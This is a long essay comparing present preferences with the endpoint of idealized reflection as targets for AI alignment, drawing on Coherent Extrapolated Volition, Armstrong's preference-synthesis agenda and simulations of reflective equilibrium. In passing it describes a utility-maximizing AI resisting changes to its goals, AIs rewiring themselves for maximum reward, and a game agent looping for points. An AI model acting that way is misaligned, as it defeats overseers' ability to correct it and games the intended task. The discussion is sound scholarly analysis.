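# Aligning AI with people's present preferences instead of the endpoint of their reflection

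## Present preferences and the endpoint of reflection as targets for AI

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, splits it into a technical question, how to encode values in a system, and a normative question, which values to encode. People change their minds when they learn facts and hear arguments, so part of the normative question is whether an AI that could predict those changes should serve the preferences a person has now or those the person would have after thinking everything through. The best-known target of the second kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Other proposals use present preferences, or ones close to them, because unlimited reflection may never reach an endpoint, may have many possible endpoints, or may end only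 after people have lost what they care about. The most detailed of these proposals, Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda, combines one person's present preferences, including contradictory ones, into a single ranking of outcomes.

Any AI that acts for someone needs a way to decide which of their preferences to follow, even if its makers never discuss the matter. MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Agent That Can Complete Tasks For You* (2025) reports that one of OpenAI's launch examples for the agent, which carries out computer tasks for users, was planning a Japanese breakfast for four and buying the ingredients. That request doesn't specify which eggs to buy or how much to spend. The agent can ask, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* describes it seeking further details to keep a task aligned with the user's goals. But the user might answer differently after an hour's thought, and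 differently again after reading about egg farming, and then the agent needs a rule for which answer to follow.

### Preferences, and preferences about preferences

A preference is a comparison that somebody makes, such as a commuter preferring the train to the bus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective evaluation, not a claim that trains are better in themselves. It also differs from a choice, since people have preferences about things they cannot choose, such as which lottery prize they win.

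Present preferences are those a person has at or close to a given time, including those they would express in answer to brief questions. They can include long-term goals as well as momentary wants. Somebody who wants to run a marathon in spring and wants to stay on the sofa tonight has both preferences now. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tests AI systems on this kind of conflict. It pairs a user's long-term goal with an immediate preference that works against it, and counts a reply as giving in if, for example, the AI stops pushing for difficult steps that the goal requires. An AI that keeps supporting the goal is still serving one of the user's present preferences.

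A utility function *u* represents a person's preferences by giving every outcome a number, such that *u*(A) > *u*(B) exactly when the person prefers A to B. If only the order matters, 2 for the train and 1 for the bus work as well as 200 and 7. Measuring the strength of preferences requires more information, usually how the person ranks gambles. For example, someone who finds the train exactly as good as a coin toss between a taxi and the bus values the train halfway between the two. A utility function can represent preferences in this way only if they are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes the person prefers one or is indifferent, and transitive, meaning that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

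People violate both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. If she starts with A, she will pay to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, which leaves her with the same stamp and 30 cents less. No utility function fits her preferences, so an AI that maximizes a utility function would have to override at least one of her comparisons.

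People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about their own preferences or about how to combine them. Yudkowsky writes, "We may want things we don't want to want." A man with a sweet tooth, for example, may wish he cared less for sugar, or may want his doctor's advice to count for more than his cravings when the two conflict.

Idealization replaces a person's actual preferences with those they would have under better conditions, such as more information or clearer reasoning. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of Yudkowsky's idea, gives the example of a friend who asks for orange juice from the refrigerator. You find no orange juice but bring lemonade, because you suppose your friend would have asked for it had they known what was there. Philosophers have also used idealization to explain what is good for a person.

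Idealization that goes beyond matters of fact often aims at something like reflective equilibrium, the philosopher John Rawls's term for a state in which a person's principles and judgments about cases fit together after mutual adjustment. Suppose a woman believes that hurting animals for fun is always wrong and also that there is nothing wrong with angling. She can restore the fit by giving up her approval of angling, weakening the principle, or, if the evidence allows, deciding that fish feel no pain. In Rawls's full version, she must consider every principle that might plausibly suit her judgments and every relevant argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* reports that he thought it "doubtful whether one can ever reach this state". Even a good fit may be temporary, because a new argument can upset it. The reflective endpoint is a stricter idea. It is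 the state, if there is one, in which further reflection would no longer change the person's values at all.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster", were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. Yudkowsky illustrates most of this with a character called Fred. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew more, he would ask for box B. Thinking faster matters when Fred has an elaborate plan that he would drop for a simpler one after another week's thought. The third condition applies Fred's own ideals to him. If he decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, the extrapolation reduces his hatred and he no longer makes that decision.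 Growing up together accounts for how people influence one another. The AI then acts where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, and leaves options open where they differ.

Yudkowsky's first objection to simply granting people's present wishes is that Fred would be disappointed on opening box A. Giving someone what he asked for is a poor way to help him if you can predict that he will regret it. Yudkowsky's other reasons concern moral growth and the difficulty of correcting errors. People still alive in 2004 could remember when black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and he saw no reason to assume that moral growth had stopped there. Some practice that looks harmless today may horrify people later. That discovery would be useless if an AI already had fixed goals, because a system that maximizes a constant utility function has reason to prevent anyone from changing it. This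 is the danger of value lock-in, in which a set of values becomes impossible or very unlikely to correct. Arbital gives the example of the ancient Greeks, who might have told a superintelligence to maximize glorious deaths in battle, leaving their descendants to live with the result.

Yudkowsky writes that a person helping a friend should extrapolate the friend's wishes only as far as the friend would readily agree. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should accept his decision. Yudkowsky's reason is that people predict each other too badly, and enjoy running each other's lives too much, for anything more ambitious. He thinks different precautions apply to an immensely powerful AI, which could grant Fred a fatal wish in an instant. Whether the rule for friends should also apply to such an AI therefore depends largely on how much better than friends it would be at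 extrapolating people's wishes.

Yudkowsky also left open how far the extrapolation should run. He measured its distance by how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At short distance, the person would agree on hearing the explanation. At medium distance, the person would agree only after long education and argument. At long distance, the person would find the result incomprehensible. He could imagine turning the world over to a long-distance volition, but wanted "a comprehensible reason" for doing so. The restatement on Arbital goes further toward the endpoint, since it asks what people would want if they had considered all the arguments and knew everything the AI knows. It presents CEV as the ideal use of a superintelligence that its builders fully trust themselves to align, and advises against attempting it with a first AI.

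### Targets in between

Designers could aim an AI at many targets between correcting a simple mistake, as in the example of Fred's box, and serving a future self the person could not understand. The target closest to the person is their present preferences as they are. Arbital describes somebody who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. An AI with this target would serve the preferred topping when only two are available, but it would have no best answer when all three are, because for each topping there is another the person prefers.

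A designer who wants an answer can have the AI make the person's present preferences consistent. The AI then has to overrule one of the three comparisons, perhaps by finding out which topping the person would pick from the full menu, but it adds no information that the person lacks. Partial idealization does add information, but it makes only certain listed corrections, such as removing false beliefs. An AI with this target would bring the lemonade but would not argue with anybody about sugar. This target still allows bad aims that survive good information, so a well-informed sadist would still want to hurt people. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* cites David Hume's view that full knowledge and sound reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harm to oneself or others.

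With limited reflection, a person's values can change along with their beliefs, but only up to a boundary, such as a week of thought, a number of steps, or a test for when to stop. Someone determined to take revenge on a rival family might give it up after one long conversation, and an AI with this target would act on the calmer preference. Research on everyday software already uses mild versions of this idea. *Compass* (2026), a study of social media feeds, uses the term "reflective preferences" for preferences that emerge as users keep considering how they want to spend their time and attention. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) suggests asking people to judge an AI's answer when they receive it and again once they have seen its consequences.

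*Constructive Alignment* (2026) likewise judges what an AI did by the person's preferences at a chosen later date. This is easier to check than a hypothetical because the later person really exists. However, the AI's actions help shape those later preferences, which is also Arbital's objection to deferring to whatever future civilizations will think. Idealization is meant to avoid this problem by admitting only changes that come about in approved ways, such as learning a fact. The reflective endpoint is at the far end of the range, where the AI would act on the values that no further reflection could change.

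Some targets do not fall on this line. An AI could promote a person's objective well-being, whatever the person prefers. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences out of their values, norms and reasons, so even a perfect record of preferences would be only a proxy for what AI should serve. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting users decide. Some may want a system that simply follows instructions, and others may want one that holds them to their higher goals, an arrangement the paper calls consented guidance when the user has authorized it. This approach is attractive, but it favors present preferences on one point, because the user's present choice determines how much idealization follows.

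### Instructions and behavior

Serving someone's present preferences is different from obeying their instructions. King Midas got his wish that everything he touched would turn to gold. In the computer game CoastRunners, an AI agent that had learned to maximize its score went in circles and never finished the race. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* uses both cases to show how far an instruction can fall short of what the person wanted. An instruction is usually good evidence of a preference, but it covers only what the speaker thought to mention.

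Behavior is also evidence of what people prefer, and it is easy to collect. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that developers often give users what their clicks suggest they want, although a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or expressing any value they hold. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* describes a logical problem identified in earlier work on learning goals from observation. Any given behavior would be optimal for a large set of different goals. A shopper who buys the same carton of eggs every week may care about the taste, the price or the hens' welfare, and the purchases are consistent with all three. Past behavior also reveals little about situations that seldom arise, such as emergencies, where a wrong guess could matter most. Proposals based on present preferences can draw on what people say and on their answers to brief questions,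 which helps to narrow down the possible explanations.

People's preferences can be faulty even when an AI has good evidence of what they are. Gabriel notes that people who have lived with poverty or discrimination sometimes lower their hopes to avoid disappointment. They may then sincerely report that they want very little. An AI that recorded their present preferences with complete accuracy would also record the effects of that poverty or discrimination.

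### Nora's case

Nora is an invented person whose AI agent plans her meals and buys her food. She enjoys meat but dislikes animal suffering. She wrongly believes that her eggs come from hens kept outdoors. She mildly wishes that her values were more consistent, and she has never thought about insects.

Nora enjoys meat and dislikes animal suffering, and these preferences conflict whenever the agent considers buying a chicken. Both are present preferences, and neither rests on any mistake that the agent knows of. To work from a utility function, the agent needs to know how much animal suffering outweighs a given amount of her pleasure at dinner, and Nora has never decided this.

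Nora's case seems similar to that of Fred's box. She wants eggs from hens that live outdoors, the agent knows that these hens do not, and she would probably agree at once to a different brand. Still, the agent could switch brands silently, tell her and let her decide, or keep buying what she asked for. It is harder to say where such corrections should end. If the agent may correct what she believes about one farm, it might also correct what she believes about the minds of pigs, which could change much more than the eggs she buys.

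Nora's wish for consistency is a weak meta-preference that competes with her strong liking for meat. It also doesn't determine how she should change, because she would be more consistent if she stopped eating animals or if she stopped minding how they live. The agent needs some basis for choosing between these changes or for leaving the conflict alone.

Nora has no preference on record about eating insects, so the agent finds a gap in her preferences when a recipe calls for cricket flour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between gaps that a person could fill in exactly one way, in several ways, or not at all. The agent could ask Nora a short question, but her answer might not show which kind of gap this is. It might report something already implicit in her other attitudes, or the wording of the question might have produced it.

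All of this assumes that the agent is shopping for Nora according to roughly her present preferences. It might instead predict what she would want after a month of reading, or after centuries of argument. It would then have to decide how much reflection to allow, and what to do if the order in which she read things changed what she ended up wanting. An agent that keeps to her present preferences avoids those decisions, but it still has to decide whether to go on using this year's preferences after she has changed her mind.

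## Why reflection may never reach a usable endpoint

If Nora's reflection ended on its own, her agent would not have to decide how much of it to allow. It could work out which values she would end up with and serve those. This plan works only if her reflection ends at, or at least converges toward, one set of values or several equally acceptable ones. Those values must also keep what mattered to her at the start, except for anything she had good reason to give up.

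The plan fails if any of these conditions fails. If Nora's reflection never settles, there is no endpoint to aim at. If it could settle in many places, the agent needs another way to choose among them, and the result may depend on which book she happened to read first. If it settles only after she has lost something she cares about, the agent has a definite but wrong target. Nobody has shown that actual people fail any of the conditions. The case against endpoint targets is that there are reasons to doubt each condition, and an AI aiming at an endpoint needs all of them to hold.

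### Cycles, drift and several stable states

Reflection can be modeled as a rule *R* that turns a person's values into the values they would have after one more round of thought. Starting from values V₀, the first round gives V₁ = *R*(V₀), the second gives V₂ = *R*(V₁), and so on. An endpoint is a set of values V* that another round would leave unchanged, so *R*(V*) = V*. Such a rule may have no endpoint, and even if it has one, a person might never reach it.

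A reader's comment on Stuart Armstrong's post *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* (2015) suggests how one person's reflection could go in a circle. Suppose a man with a quiet life decides that a more sociable life would be better, and then that a famous one would be better still. But when he compares the famous life with the quiet one, he prefers the quiet one. If each round of reflection moves him to whichever life looks better than his current ideal, he will cycle through the three forever, and more time to think will only change which one he favors when somebody checks.

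Values can also drift without ever repeating. Suppose a woman's concern for people in the distant future, relative to her concern for her neighbors, has a weight of 1, then 2 after a round of reflection, then 3, then 4, and so on without limit, so that there is no endpoint. If the weight instead went from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75, with each increase half the size of the last, it would keep rising but approach 2, and an AI could aim at 2. Endless change is therefore a problem only if the changes don't shrink fast enough. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the same post, gives a reason to expect that they won't. If values are adaptations to people's surroundings, including their society, they will keep changing as long as society does. Sotala suggests asking what we want the process of change to be like instead of looking for its final state.

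Nora's conflict over meat can illustrate how reflection can have several stable states. Suppose the priority she gives to animal suffering over her own pleasure ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Suppose also that her wish for consistency pushes her away from the middle, so each round of reflection doubles her distance from 0.5 until she reaches 0 or 1. If she starts at 0.51, she passes through 0.52, 0.54, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.82 and stops at 1, as a vegetarian. If she starts at 0.49, she reaches 0 after the same number of rounds, untroubled by how animals live. A good lunch on the day the agent measured her values could shift her starting point from 0.51 to 0.49 and so change where she ends up.

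A value may also split because the concept behind it does. In the 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong says that an old concept sometimes has only one real successor and sometimes several. For example, the everyday idea of hot and cold led to both the physicist's temperature, which relates changes in energy to changes in entropy, and the sensation that neuroscientists study. Similarly, Nora might want natural food and then learn that food with few additives and food made by traditional methods are often different. Her original preference may not determine which she should now want.

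### Values that judge themselves

Armstrong argued in a 2015 post that even a process that stops may stop in a bad place. He had noticed a pattern in several seemingly unrelated problems, including AIs that alter themselves to receive the maximum reward, AIs that build successors dangerously unlike themselves, and people who seek reflective equilibrium. In each case, the test for whether the process has finished is self-referential, and errors are likely to make it finish in the wrong state.

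Someone trying to make their moral views consistent adjusts principles and judgments until they no longer want to change them, at which point they are judging their final values by those same values. Their original values start the process, but the test for stopping doesn't refer to them. If something goes wrong on the way, the person can end up fully satisfied with values that would have appalled them at the start. Armstrong applies this to CEV. Nasty extrapolated values would be coherent and include no desire for further change. Good ones would too, so we can't use coherence to tell them apart.

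He notes that some moral realists, who believe in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion, might welcome a test that leaves out the starting values, because a good process should be free to abandon those values if they were mistaken. But he thinks these processes have many stable states, and at most a few of them could match the moral truth.

Any long course of reflection will contain errors, whether from faulty computation, confused concepts or the weakness of human brains. In an open-ended process, these errors might cancel out over time. But if a process stays in any stable state it enters, one error may be enough to put it in such a state for good. Errors made early in a long process can also greatly change where it ends.

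Armstrong describes a person who values both preserving human cultures and individual freedom. Reconciling the two is hard, and the person could make it much easier at any moment by abandoning one. A value abandoned this way is unlikely to return, since the main reason to restore it would have been the value itself. He also describes someone who explores a possible future and becomes so enamored of it that they override every objection they had.

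A small risk of losing a value in each round of reflection would add up over many rounds. Suppose, for illustration, that each round carries an independent 1% risk of permanently losing a given value. The value survives *n* rounds with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for 100 rounds and about 0.007 for 500. Someone with ten such values, each at risk independently, would have about one chance in 23,000 of keeping them all for 100 rounds.

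These figures depend heavily on losses being permanent. If a lost value had a 1% chance of returning in each round, the person would hold it about half the time in the long run, and with a 5% chance, about five-sixths of the time. The figures also depend on the risk staying constant. If it started at 1% and halved with every round, the value would have about a 98% chance of surviving forever. Armstrong's argument is therefore much weaker if people can recover what they lose, or if reflection gets safer as it goes on.

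One commenter on the post thinks people can recover the values they lose. On this view, careful reflection replaces an old value with better-defined ones, and a person who notices that the new values fail to capture the old one can go back and repair them. But according to a later comment in the exchange, values can disappear just because they are burdensome, even when they are consistent with everything else a person believes. Westerners, for example, have largely stopped honoring their ancestors, who cannot demand that they resume.

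But people should give up some values. Another reader suggested a rule that reflection may never make a person's morality simpler, which would prevent the easy solution of resolving a conflict between values by dropping one of them. Someone replied that a person with one moral code for people of one race and another for everybody else would simplify their morality by applying the same code to everyone, and most people would call that an improvement. Armstrong's argument needs some way to tell the loss of a value from the correction of a mistake. The person's satisfaction afterward can't distinguish the two, since they would be satisfied in either case.

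Armstrong lists four kinds of remedy: reducing errors, specifying the right values in advance, staying close to the starting point, and learning to recognize and avoid bad stable states. Proposals based on present preferences mostly rely on staying close to the starting point, and some add a stopping test based on the person's initial values.

### Computer models of reflective equilibrium

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulated groups of ten agents to study how often reflection leads to the same views. Each agent uses a principle to accept or reject cases. A case is a string of yes-or-no features, and a principle consists of a central case and a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can change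 the central case, change the limit, suppress the intuition or postpone the case. Every agent is certain to reach an equilibrium, because agents never reverse a verdict and consider no case more than twice.

The agents seldom reached the same equilibrium. When ten agents started with different principles, they typically ended in close to ten different equilibria. Agents that all started with the same principle still diverged, and they diverged more when they had more intuitions, because every conflict between an intuition and a principle gave them another choice to make. They did well at reaching a shared equilibrium only when they also had the same habits for resolving conflicts, the same ranking of features, the same number of intuitions and the same order of cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider this combination very unlikely among real people.

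Ten agents with the same starting principle can also represent ten ways Nora's reflection might go. On this reading, the simulation supports the worry that reflection has many possible endpoints. It provides no evidence about whether reflection stops, because Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the agents to stop. The agents also never communicate, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that communication would make the agents converge much more reliably.

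Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, obtained more encouraging results with a model by Beisbart, Betz and Brun. Here an agent has a set of commitments, which are sentences it accepts, and a theory that is supposed to account for them. It revises the theory and the commitments in turn to raise the score

*Z* = 0.55*A* + 0.35*S* + 0.10*F*,

where *A* measures how well the theory accounts for the commitments, *S* measures how systematic the theory is, and *F* measures how close the commitments remain to the initial ones. A full equilibrium has the highest score available, and its theory accounts for all of the agent's commitments and implies nothing else.

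One set of simulations used pairs of agents that faced the same randomly generated arguments about seven sentences but started from different commitments. Of 26,000 starting set-ups, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and in the others the process stopped short of one. Of those 13,621, 10,440 (77%) had a single possible result. The rest could reach different results because the model breaks ties at random. In 2,444 pairs, both agents had a single possible result, and the two agents' results matched in 648 of these pairs (27%).

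Reflection still brought the agents closer, raising the share of pairs with compatible commitments from 7% to 31%. Freivogel also ran simulations from every one of the 2,186 possible sets of initial commitments. Typically, about 870 of these sets led to a full equilibrium, and there were only about 22 different equilibria among them. However, for every sentence, some equilibrium included it and another included its negation. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify several incompatible views without justifying every view. That may be enough for a theory of justification, but an AI that has to act on one of the 22 equilibria still needs a way to choose between them.

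One of Freivogel's examples also shows how a starting judgment can disappear. An agent starts out believing that a judge must not have an innocent person executed to save five hostages, that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and that a bystander must not push a man in front of the trolley to save five. It ends up with the theory that one must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone, and gives up its belief about diverting the trolley. This is a full equilibrium, even though the score gives the agent some credit for keeping its initial commitments. So a test that takes the starting values into account can still allow their loss if it gives them too little weight.

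Random arguments about seven sentences are very different from anyone's actual moral reasoning. Freivogel expects more ties and more possible results in realistic cases, which might involve more than a hundred sentences.

### Disagreement between people

CEV depends on each person's own reflection and also on agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, argue that much thinking about AI alignment assumes such agreement. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational people with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and free from bias and coercion, would eventually share the same beliefs and values. They compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent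 geometry. They think researchers can likewise work on AI safety without assuming this convergence.

They also doubt that the axiom is true. Some disagreements seem to survive more education, more information and more time to think. Christians believe each person has a soul, and Buddhists deny it. Societies differ over whether fairness means equal shares, shares according to need, rewards for effort or respect for rank. They even differ over whether an argument should rest on a repeatable experiment, a sacred text, the wisdom of elders or the consensus of a community. This last disagreement is the most serious for endpoint targets, because whoever designs the idealized reflection has to decide what counts as a good argument, and that decision may largely determine where people end up.

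The evidence comes from people with limited time, information and patience, and nobody has observed people under the conditions that the axiom describes. Lasting disagreement therefore makes convergence less likely but cannot rule it out, and Leibo and colleagues say that whether people would converge is an empirical question. They are less convincing when they decline to assume convergence even on questions that people would ordinarily call factual. A visit to the farm would settle whether Nora's hens live outdoors, for example. They accept that better information can resolve some disagreements. For the others, they recommend managing conflict as courts and legislatures do, with AI systems that different communities can adapt to their own norms and that answer to several overlapping authorities.

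Armstrong suspects that more reflection could make people disagree more. In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, he imagines a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, a libertarian and a utilitarian. Their ideologies reveal little about whether they are polite to their neighbors, more about how they vote, and a great deal about how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. Extrapolation brings people closer to that last choice, where one person's ideal world may be terrible to another. One reader of the post proposed first finding what humanity agrees on, then extrapolating.

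One commenter replies that an AI could, instead of extrapolating people's slogans, model how they would respond to specific, real-life situations if they expected the consequences that the AI expects, which would remove much of the influence of abstract ideology. Another commenter notes that cooperation has tended to increase over history, so people who had matured further might be more willing to compromise. Both replies are plausible, but neither establishes how much disagreement would remain.

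### CEV's provisions for disagreement

Leibo and colleagues take CEV to treat disagreement as a mistake that idealization should filter out. Yudkowsky, however, thought it "quite unlikely that there is a grand unifying theory" of what people should care about, and he planned for extrapolations that diverge. He called the unpredictability of a person's extrapolated wishes "spread" and their self-contradictions "muddle". Both were supposed to weaken the AI's reasons for acting, especially when the action would promote something rather than prevent it. Suppose our distant future selves have an 80% chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

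When spread and muddle grow too large, a young AI of this kind should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down in an orderly way rather than guess, so that a hopeless attempt fails "visibly and safely". Later in the same document, Yudkowsky made his detailed rules about agreement and influence optional, because a built-in requirement to compromise would be very hard to remove. Arbital keeps the main idea, with the example that if nearly everybody's extrapolated wishes oppose being killed by a runaway AI but differ over pizza toppings, CEV should prevent the killing and leave the pizza alone. If the extrapolation found no agreement even about the killing, its designers should suspect that they had defined it badly.

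The same approach could work for one person. Nora's agent could predict many courses her reflection might take and act only where they agree. Suppose she stops buying the mislabeled eggs in all of them but gives up meat in only half. The agent would then switch her eggs and leave the decision about meat to her. For the person with circular pizza preferences, Arbital suggests working out what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer depends heavily on how somebody explains this to them, the helper can use a simpler method, such as letting them choose their own toppings.

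This is a good reply to the worries about cycles, drift and scattered endpoints, since an AI could in principle detect all of these and hold back. But it might then hold back on most of the questions people wanted help with. The reply is weaker against Armstrong's worry about bad stable states. If most possible courses of reflection drop the same value because dropping it makes everything easier, their results will match, and the AI will find nothing wrong.

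Yudkowsky considered an outside check, a "Last Judge" who would look at the predicted result and either approve or reject it. He was uneasy about this because it could let people from an earlier time veto the future. Many Americans of 1800, for example, would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

He was also untroubled by the possibility of several endpoints, each the best by its own criterion, as long as all were good places to live. The programmers' choices might then have a huge effect on humanity's future, but so might something as trivial as a bird chirping outside their window. If every endpoint is good, an arbitrary choice among them does little harm.

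However, somebody has to judge that the endpoints are all good, and a person's approval of the endpoint she reached doesn't help. Nora the vegetarian and Nora the untroubled meat eater might each be glad not to have become the other. Present-day Nora could decide whether she would mind becoming either, but then she would be using her present values to separate acceptable endpoints from unacceptable ones.

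### Present preferences as the alternative

Doubts about endpoints are not enough to justify making Nora's present values the target, which is different from using them to check an endpoint. Her present preferences also conflict with one another, change from year to year and depend partly on how the agent words its questions. They are as accidental as any endpoint, since she would have different ones if she had grown up on a farm or read other books. Anyone who rejects endpoints because they depend on the path taken has to explain why the path Nora has already taken deserves more trust.

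Armstrong's worry about lost values also applies mainly to long reflection. In the invented example, a value has a 99% chance of surviving one round, so the risk is small if that round corrects a serious mistake. This is a reason to limit reflection rather than avoid it entirely. Leibo and colleagues show that one can also reject the endpoint without turning to individual preferences, by relying on institutions that help people with different values live together. Defenders of present preferences therefore need a further argument for them, and have to say which of Nora's passing wants, long-term goals and answers to questions count.

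## What counts as a present preference and how far it reaches

Stuart Armstrong's June 2019 agenda covers only the preferences one person has at about one moment. Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to build an adequate utility function from them rather than an elegant one, because pursuing elegance might sacrifice preferences that people really have. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the proposal as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an AI infers goals from evidence about a person instead of receiving them from a programmer. The AI does most of the inferring, but its designers must supply the right assumptions about what a preference is.

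Researchers first need a way to find the preferences inside people's mental models of the world and how strong each one is. They then need a way to combine these into one utility function, in which meta-preferences can change how much other preferences count. Armstrong also discusses how a real AI might approximate the result. He leaves open how to combine different people's utility functions.

He thought there was at least a 10% chance that a safe AI could be built this way, and a 95% chance that some of the ideas would be very useful for other approaches to alignment. He saw many gaps in the details but no large conceptual ones, though he warned that the organizers of the Dartmouth conference, who in the 1950s planned to make great progress on AI in a summer, could have said the same. When a reader called the project ambitious, he replied that any AI that shapes most of humanity's future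 will contain some answer to these questions, whether or not anyone has written it down.

### Why behavior is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that watching what people do is not enough to work out what they want, even for an observer who can predict a person's every action. They describe a person as a reward function *R*, which holds the person's goals, and a planner *p*, which turns goals into actions and includes every bias and weakness. The observer knows the person's behavior π in all situations and looks for a pair (*p*, *R*) that satisfies *p*(*R*) = π.

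Suppose Nora always buys chicken on weeknights and lentils on Sundays. At least four explanations predict this perfectly, and an AI serving her goals would act differently under each.

| What Nora wants | How she reasons | What the AI would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken on weeknights, lentils on Sundays | Perfectly | The same as Nora |
| Lentils on weeknights, chicken on Sundays | She always picks what she wants least | The opposite of what Nora buys |
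| Lentils every day | Well on Sundays, but she gives in to temptation after work | Lentils every day |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed routine | Anything |

The same construction works for any goal, because some possible planner ignores that goal and still produces the observed behavior. More observation doesn't help, since the observer already knows everything Nora would do. Whatever the AI does, its loss under some possible goal is at least half the largest loss that any course of action could cause.

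When several explanations fit the same behavior, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of it. By this measure, the perfect reasoner, the perfectly bad reasoner and the follower of routine are all simple explanations, because each adds only a few lines to a description of the behavior. Reversing both the goals and the planner in any explanation also gives another explanation of about the same length. An AI therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Nora wants something or wants its opposite.

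The explanation most people would find reasonable, that Nora gives in to temptation, probably takes longer to state because it has to specify which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. The shift was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals would have to specify the size of every such bias. People's judgments about what is rational also differ between cultures, and one person's judgments can change with the order of the questions.

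This part of the argument is a conjecture. A critic on the forum LessWrong replied that the reasonable explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to generate human behavior, since brains are complicated too. The critic added that the same argument would imply that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the universe's starting conditions, which few philosophers of science would accept. Another participant thought that the simplest way to predict people would probably not divide into goals and planning at all. The criticism weakens the claim that simplicity favors absurd explanations, but it is less effective against the reversed pair, which predicts everything the original does and is barely longer. If an AI cannot rule out the reverse of Nora's goals, it cannot reliably choose what to buy for her.

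Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI needs assumptions about what counts as a goal or a mistake, which it can't get from observing behavior. They call these normative assumptions. People make them constantly when they judge one another. For example, someone who sees Nora buy chicken after a long day and says she was too tired to resist is assuming that buying it was a mistake.

### Comparisons inside a mental model

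Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate a way forward with a hand of poker. Alice has a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens, and Bob is betting confidently. She calls. She may want money and have calculated that four tens are unlikely, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has them. The two goals are opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

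But the two versions of Alice go through different steps. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below 50%. Someone who could inspect those steps could tell which goal she has.

Armstrong's agenda looks for preferences in people's thinking. Its basic unit is the partial preference, a comparison inside a person's mental model in which one thing varies and the rest is held fixed. Examples are the thought "I wish I was rich" and reluctance to walk down an alley for fear of being mugged. *Toy model piece #4* writes the two values of the varying thing as *y*⁺ and *y*⁻ and the fixed background as *z*. The person prefers *y*⁺ if the world (*y*⁺, *z*) is better than the world (*y*⁻, *z*) for any *z*, as when someone prefers a chocolate ice cream to a kick in the groin, all else being equal. Each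 comparison also has a weight for how strongly the person prefers one side.

This definition avoids the result about behavior because mental models are facts about the brain. Two people who always act alike can have different preferences if different mental processes produce their actions. The definition is still a normative assumption. Armstrong acknowledges that he chooses to call these comparisons preferences and that "the universe does not compel us to do so." A designer could instead define preferences by bodily signs of pleasure or the results of long reflection. One advantage of Armstrong's choice is that people would usually recognize the comparisons as their own. But as one reader of the agenda pointed out, it leaves no independent record of Nora's true preferences against which to check the AI's results. Armstrong agreed and said this was why he spoke of constructing a utility function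 rather than learning one.

A commenter on *One-step hypothetical preferences*, a post that develops the definition, doubts that anything in the mind is a preference. On this view, "preference" is a name people give to patterns in their actions. The commenter gives the example of someone who prefers an apple to an orange today and the reverse tomorrow. Armstrong replies that such preferences depend on circumstances, so the two don't conflict. The commenter accepts this but worries that if people can so easily miss a relevant condition when choosing fruit, they'll miss conditions that matter more.

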